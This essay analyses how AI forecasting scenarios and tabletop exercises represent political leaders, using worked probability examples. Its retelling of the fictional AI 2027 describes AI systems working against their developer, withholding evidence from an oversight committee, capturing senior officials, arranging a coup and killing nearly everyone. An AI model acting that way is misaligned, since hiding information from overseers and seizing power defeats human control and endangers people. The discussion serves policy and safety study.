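| Delay to the remote-access rule | Trump's written instructions to Lutnick | He withdrew or weakened his approval | He gave clear orders that Lutnick ignored |
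| Accord with AI companies | Drafts exchanged with the companies | Trump removed stricter terms that his officials and the companies had accepted | The companies refused stricter terms |
| November "guardrails" | Both interpreters' notes | The leaders settled on limits that their officials had not prepared | They repeated phrases from their briefing papers |
| Ant's cancelled share sale | Regulators' papers from October 2020 | They planned to let it go ahead | They had already decided to stop it |

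Some of the American evidence could become public soon if Congress demands documents from the Commerce Department. The public can't request Trump's presidential records until five years after he leaves office, which would be January 2034, and he can keep some of them closed until 2041. Under Chinese law, government archives generally open after 25 years, so the papers on Ant would open in 2045, but officials can keep sensitive ones closed for longer.

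## How AI scenario models should represent leaders

People planning for advanced AI need estimates of leaders' influence now and can't wait for archives to open, as historians can. They use scenario models, which are written stories, tabletop exercises and simulations of how AI development could unfold. These models usually cover chips and companies in detail but leave the leaders vague.

How AI scenario models represent leaders can matter in the real world, because politicians read them. Vice-President JD Vance read the best-known one, *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

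### The leaders in *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a fictional forecast, told mostly month by month, in which an American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that take over its research. China's leading company, DeepCent, is a few months behind. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

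The US president in the story is unnamed and expresses few opinions. In February 2027 a staffer gives him a memo with options ranging from business as usual to nationalising OpenBrain. He defers to advisers from the technology industry, who argue that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". After China steals one of OpenBrain's models, he authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent. By August he worries that AI systems might flatter and betray him as people have done, but OpenBrain reassures him.

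China's general secretary has more personality. He prefers manufacturing to software and distrusts software companies, which fits Xi Jinping's crackdown on technology firms. In mid-2026 hawks in the party persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race, and he starts to nationalise Chinese AI research.

A committee of executives and officials, rather than either man, makes the most important decision. In September 2027 OpenBrain's researchers find signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against the company. After a whistleblower leaks their memo in October, the new committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and by 2030 AI has killed nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and humanity survives.

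At least two of the ten members must therefore vote differently in the two endings. The scenario attributes the slowdown vote to public pressure and the members' own fears, but the public is just as angry before the other vote. It never describes the members who vote differently, although human survival depends on them.

In the race ending, the president has one more chance to pause. Chinese researchers have frightened the general secretary with evidence that AI systems may be impossible to trust, and he offers major concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" He nods, and the race continues. Another president might have asked what the concessions were before deciding.

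*AI 2027* models what leaders hear more carefully. In the race ending, a later system, Agent-5, keeps the committee from ever seeing evidence that would persuade its members to stop. Agent-5 then becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials, a form of adviser capture in which the adviser is software.

In AI 2027, neither the United States nor China suddenly loses its leader while the race is still undecided. In the slowdown ending, the vice-president wins the 2028 election, so power passes to a colleague who defends the same policies. AI systems arrange a coup that brings down China's government around 2030, but only after the two countries have made a deal. Before that deal, nobody in high office has a stroke, resigns in a scandal or loses a leadership struggle.

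### A wise president by assumption

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027*, which was a prediction, with a second long scenario, *AI 2040*, which is a recommendation. In the new scenario, the United States and China agree to monitor each other's data centres, and they delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander explains that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals behave as they plausibly would. A "hypothetical wise statesman president" proposes the agreement, and China accepts because it shares American fears about AI and prefers a tie to losing. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". The scenario doesn't specify who wins the 2028 election, only that the winner carries out the policy they campaigned on.

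That is a fair way to present a plan, since readers need to see what would happen if a government followed it. But this approach can't show how likely a government is to follow the plan, or for how long. Alexander thinks the biggest danger of moving too slowly is that the deal falls apart, and he cites the Iran nuclear agreement as a warning. Trump, who had not signed that agreement, withdrew the United States from it.

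For an AI deal signed in 2029 to last until 2040, at least one later US president would have to keep it, because the president who signed it would have to leave office by January 2037. China would probably have a new leader by then too, as Xi would turn 87 in 2040. If each new leader had a 20 per cent chance of abandoning the deal (an invented number), it would have a 64 per cent chance of surviving two changes of leader and a 51 per cent chance of surviving three.

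The plan's inspections are better at preventing a country from cheating secretly than from withdrawing openly. Alexander reports that the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a country using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But a new leader who expelled the inspectors could immediately use nearly all of the country's chips.

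Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most likely to attract China, including access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like a way of holding China down. If he is right, even two cautious leaders might find no terms that both could accept.

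Other recent scenarios vary the companies or the technology. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind it. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* describes a range of futures so that officials can test a policy against all of them. Modellers could similarly test policies against different leaders by keeping the technology fixed and changing who is in office.

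### Incentives, whims and surprises

The AI Futures Project recommends "scenario scrutiny", which means working out step by step what would happen if someone tried to carry out a plan. One of its tests is whether the world in the scenario is in equilibrium, meaning roughly that each major actor is following its own incentives. A reader commenting on the project's post about this objected that the test fails with people like Trump. In theory, a public insult from Xi about America's AI programme should change nothing, because both countries' incentives stay the same, but the reader was sure it would change American policy a great deal.

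The reply defended the test as a sanity check. A plan that works only if a major actor ignores its incentives has a weakness, though the planner can argue that this actor probably will.

A leader's incentives and character both matter, and a model can include both. Incentives can determine what the leader does on average, and character can determine how far individual decisions stray from that average.

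MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay of one researcher's personal views, criticises the scenario for being "unrealistically smooth". The scenario was written by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next. A long run of likely events is itself unlikely, even if each one is sensible. If a leader makes 12 important decisions, with a 15 per cent chance of doing something surprising each time, the chance of no surprises is 0.85¹², or about 14 per cent.

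The essay also disputes the portrayal of the president. It calls Trump "wildly unpredictable" and considers a president who defers to his advisers too sane to resemble him. It says Trump might also do nothing, especially if something else distracted him. It expects Xi to try to keep pace with the United States, without suddenly becoming convinced that superintelligence is important.

Events have already been less smooth than the scenario in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, China relies on smuggled chips, older chips and domestic ones in mid-2026. Eight months after its publication, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200 chip.

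This is hard to fix in a single story. As the MIRI essay points out, adding a strange event would make the story more realistic in general but less likely to be right in its details, because that particular event probably won't happen. A simulation avoids the problem by including different surprises each time it runs.

### Tabletop exercises without a president

In a tabletop exercise, people play officials, companies or countries and decide what to do as a crisis develops. Often nobody plays the president. RAND's *Day After AGI* exercises, for example, simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security. The participants discuss a crisis and recommend a response to the president, who does not attend the meeting.

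In *Responding to the Unknown*, an Institute for Security and Technology exercise about Chinese AGI, players represented China and US agencies such as the CIA. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* describes the game *Intelligence Rising*, in which each team plays "USA, China, Tencent or Alphabet". The members of a team playing a country have to reach some agreement, so the team behaves more like a committee than like one powerful person.

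RAND's design is useful for studying advice. But the exercise ends with a recommendation, so it can't show what happens when a president rejects advice, as Joe Biden did when he withdrew from Afghanistan.

The AI Futures Project has varied the leaders in its own games. In one game, the US executive was more worried about AI and more competent than the players expected a real one to be. It led an international pause, and the humans easily kept control. In another, China had the worried and competent government, and the AI systems won easily. A player in both games thought China had much less leverage because the United States had more computing power and was in a position to refuse a deal.

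These games suggest that a cautious leader can achieve more in the country that is ahead. But there were only two games, and the players' personalities may have affected the results. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly in the second game.

Organisers could separate the effect of a leader's views from the effect of the person playing the leader by giving someone the role of president, choosing that president's views at random, and running the same scenario many times. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one RAND scenario. Suppose three of those runs had included a president who favoured a deal and three a president who opposed one. If exactly three runs had ended in a deal, there would be a one in ten chance that all three had the same kind of president, even if the president's views made no difference. With ten runs, five of each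 kind and five deals, that chance would be less than one in a hundred.

Language models could play hundreds of games cheaply, but they may be poor stand-ins for presidents. The models that Solopova and colleagues tested often made different choices from students who faced the same crises.

### Building leaders into a model

A modeller should first list the decisions that only a leader can make. A reader of the AI Futures Project suggested good questions for this, including who has the authority to decide, who can override them, and which actors the scenario's author assumes will comply without enforcement. The list should include options the modeller dislikes. A reader of *AI 2040*, for example, complained that it leaves out a government takeover of the AI companies, which could be popular with voters.

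*AI 2027* already contains several decisions that a different leader might have made differently:

| Decision | What the leader does in the story | What another leader might do | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to nationalise OpenBrain | Follows advisers who oppose it | Take over the company | How the president has treated companies that defied him |
| How to respond to the theft of a model | Orders cyberattacks | Ignore it, or demand something in return | Responses to earlier Chinese hacking |
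| Whether to centralise Chinese AI research | Centralises it in mid-2026 | Stay slightly behind and copy | Five-year plans and state spending |
| Whether to discuss a pause | Refuses while ahead | Ask for terms and inspections | Earlier talks, and agreements kept or broken |

Modellers should give each leader a range of possible characters, based on public acts such as orders, vetoes, appointments and treaties. They should not guess at a leader's mental health. They should also include other people who could plausibly hold the office, such as the vice-president, the likely nominees of both American parties and the members of China's Politburo Standing Committee.

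It helps to write each leader as a rule, such as "accept a pause if inspectors can visit the rival's data centres", so that the same leader can act differently as circumstances change. In *AI 2027*, the general secretary wants a pause when China is losing, and the president refuses one when the United States is winning. If each man would have made the other's choice in the other's position, their positions rather than their characters explain the result.

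A policy reversal is good evidence that a leader is erratic only if the leader's situation and information stayed much the same. Trump's changes of policy on Nvidia's chips are hard to interpret because his situation was changing, with China restricting rare earths for part of that time.

The model should also include the chance that each leader leaves office through death, illness, an election or a coup. A departure should start a transition period in which companies keep building AI but nobody has the authority to make a deal. Suppose a single opportunity for a deal comes at a random moment in a two-year scenario. Life tables give about a one-in-six chance that at least one of two men of Trump's and Xi's ages would die in that time. If a transition lasts six months, there is about a 4 per cent chance that the opportunity falls within one. If the struggle for power lasts until the end of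 the scenario, the chance is about 8 per cent. Sudden deaths would change the overall forecast only slightly, even though they could decide the outcome in the runs where they happen.

The model should next include an information filter, which in its simplest form is the probability that a warning reaches the leader in time and that the leader believes it. The modeller can lower this probability where officials fear bringing bad news, or where agencies report to the leader separately and can't check one another. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI system Agent-5 reduces it almost to zero.

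The modeller can then run the scenario thousands of times. In each run, the computer randomly selects each leader's character, whether anyone leaves office and whether the warnings arrive, then calculates the result. The modeller can also replay a run with the same technology, accidents and luck, changing only the leader. This gives the outcome under both leaders, Y(a) and Y(b), though only in the simulation.

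### Two leaders and one deal

This example uses invented numbers. The leaders of the United States and China might agree to slow AI development. Each leader is open to a deal with probability 0.5, independently of the other. If both are open, they reach a deal with probability 0.4. Otherwise the probability is 0.05, because events or other people might still force an agreement.

Both leaders are open a quarter of the time, so the overall chance of a deal is

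0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.1375, or 13.75 per cent.

To find out how much the leaders explain, compare two variances. An event that happens with probability *P* has a variance of *P*(1 − *P*), which here is 0.1375 × 0.8625, or about 0.119. The part that comes from the leaders' characters is

0.25 × 0.75 × (0.4 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.023.

Dividing 0.023 by 0.119 gives about 19 per cent.

A deal is eight times as likely with two open leaders as with any other pair, but even two open leaders fail to agree 60 per cent of the time, so most of the variation in whether a deal happens comes from factors other than the leaders' characters. Someone who knew both leaders' characters would have a much better estimate of the chance of a deal, but still couldn't predict confidently whether one would happen.

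The two leaders' characters together explain 19 per cent of the variance. The president's character alone explains about 6.5 per cent, and the Chinese leader's alone explains the same. The remaining 6.5 per cent comes from the combination, because an open leader achieves little without an open partner. Crediting either leader with half of the 19 per cent would therefore be misleading.

Modellers should also state which measure they use. Berry and Fowler's figure of 24 per cent for economic growth was a ratio of standard deviations. On that measure, the leaders in this example would account for 44 per cent.

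Now add an information filter. Suppose the leaders will agree only if each has heard a convincing warning about the dangers of AI, and a warning reaches each leader with probability 0.6. Both are open and both hear the warning only 9 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6). The chance of a deal falls to 8.15 per cent, and the share that the leaders' characters explain falls to about 4 per cent:

| How warnings arrive | Chance of a deal if both leaders are open | Overall chance of a deal | Share of variance that leaders explain |
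|---|---|---|---|
| Both leaders always hear them | 40% | 13.75% | 19% |
| Each hears separately, with probability 0.6 | 17.6% | 8.15% | 4% |
| Both hear or neither does, with probability 0.6 | 26% | 10.25% | 9% |

The last row could represent a public accident or a demonstration that both governments watch together. A shared event like this makes a deal more likely than separate warnings do, because it never leaves one leader alarmed and the other unaware.

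Because leaders choose their advisers, the small share in the middle row can understate leaders' influence. If leaders who are open to a deal also appoint people who pass on 90 per cent of warnings, the overall chance rises to about 12 per cent and the leaders' share to about 14 per cent. A modeller who treats the filter as separate from the leader will miss this effect.

### Erratic leaders and rare events

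A model that gives every leader an average character will underestimate rare events. Suppose a leader's responses to crises are scored for aggressiveness, where 0 is the usual response, 1 is a tough response such as new sanctions, and anything above 3 is an attack on a rival's data centres. Suppose also that the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with a standard deviation of 1 for a steady leader and 2 for an erratic leader with the same average.

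The attack threshold is three standard deviations from the steady leader's average but only one and a half from the erratic leader's. Doubling the standard deviation therefore raises the chance of an attack from 0.13 to 6.7 per cent, or about fiftyfold. The table adds a hawk, who is as steady as the first leader but has an average of 1:

| Leader | Average | Standard deviation | Tough response or worse | Attack in one crisis | At least one attack in ten crises |
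|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 1 | 16% | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| Hawkish | 1 | 1 | 50% | 2.3% | 21% |
| Erratic | 0 | 2 | 31% | 6.7% | 50% |

The hawk is tough more often than the erratic leader but about a third as likely to attack. An observer judging by everyday decisions might think the hawk is more dangerous. The equilibrium test has a similar weakness, because a plan can suit both countries' incentives and still fail when one leader departs far from those incentives.

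Averaging leaders' characters before running the model considerably understates the risk of an attack. If half of all plausible leaders are steady and half are erratic, the chance of an attack in one crisis is 3.4 per cent, but it falls to 2.3 per cent if the model uses a single leader with the average standard deviation of 1.5.

An erratic leader is also about 50 times as likely to cross −3, on the other side of the bell curve, which might represent an extraordinary concession. Ronald Reagan's offer at Reykjavik was far outside the usual range of American policy, although one unusual offer doesn't make a leader erratic. But an erratic leader who made such an offer could withdraw it the following week.

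Constraints can reduce the danger without removing it. If generals and advisers stopped nine out of ten orders to attack, the erratic leader's chance of attacking in one crisis would fall to 0.67 per cent. That is still about five times the chance that the steady leader would attack if nobody could stop him.

All these figures assume a bell curve, but too few leaders have faced a decision about bombing data centres to show whether it fits. Modellers have to estimate the spread from ordinary decisions and assume that the same pattern holds for extreme ones. A small error in that estimate can change the results greatly. For example, a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 2 would cut the chance of an attack by about two-thirds.

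### Are the inputs only guesses?

A sceptic can fairly say that nobody knows whether the probability that a leader is open to a deal is 0.5, and a result such as 13.75 per cent makes a guess look like a measurement. Extra inputs also give modellers more ways to reach the answer they wanted. A model that ignores leaders can work quite well. Easterly and Pennings's best estimates of individual leaders' effects on growth were only slightly more accurate than assuming that every leader had the same effect.

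But a model that leaves leaders out still makes a guess about them. In the example with no information filter, the chance of a deal is 13.75 per cent. It rises to 22.5 per cent if the president is certain to be open, as in *AI 2040*, and falls to 5 per cent if the president is certain to refuse, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*. Anyone who treats either story as a forecast is assuming one of these extremes, perhaps without noticing.

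This reply shows that modellers can't avoid guessing, but it doesn't show that their guesses are good. They can at least find out which guesses matter, by changing one at a time:

| Change to the example | Overall chance of a deal | Share of variance that leaders explain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.75% | 19% |
| Each leader is open with probability 0.2 | 6.4% | 8% |
| Each leader is open with probability 0.8 | 27.4% | 14% |
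| Two open leaders reach a deal 10% of the time | 6.25% | 1% |
| Two open leaders reach a deal 80% of the time | 23.75% | 58% |

The leaders' share depends much more on whether two willing leaders could make a deal work than on how willing they are. Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that an AI treaty between equals wouldn't hold puts him near the fourth row, and the AI Futures Project's confidence in inspections puts it nearer the last. Research on how to inspect data centres could therefore do more to settle how much leaders matter than further study of their personalities.

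Modellers can also test their guesses against events. Using only what people knew at the end of 2025, they could build one version of a model with a range of leaders and another in which every president acts alike. Both versions would give probabilities for what happened in 2026, such as a safety accord with AI companies, a formal AI dialogue with China and new limits on remote access to chips. One year contains too few decisions for a firm conclusion, and modellers who already know the results may unintentionally let them influence the model. They would do better to publish forecasts for 2027 now and score them as the decisions are made. If the version with different leaders forecasts no better than the other, modellers should remove those differences.
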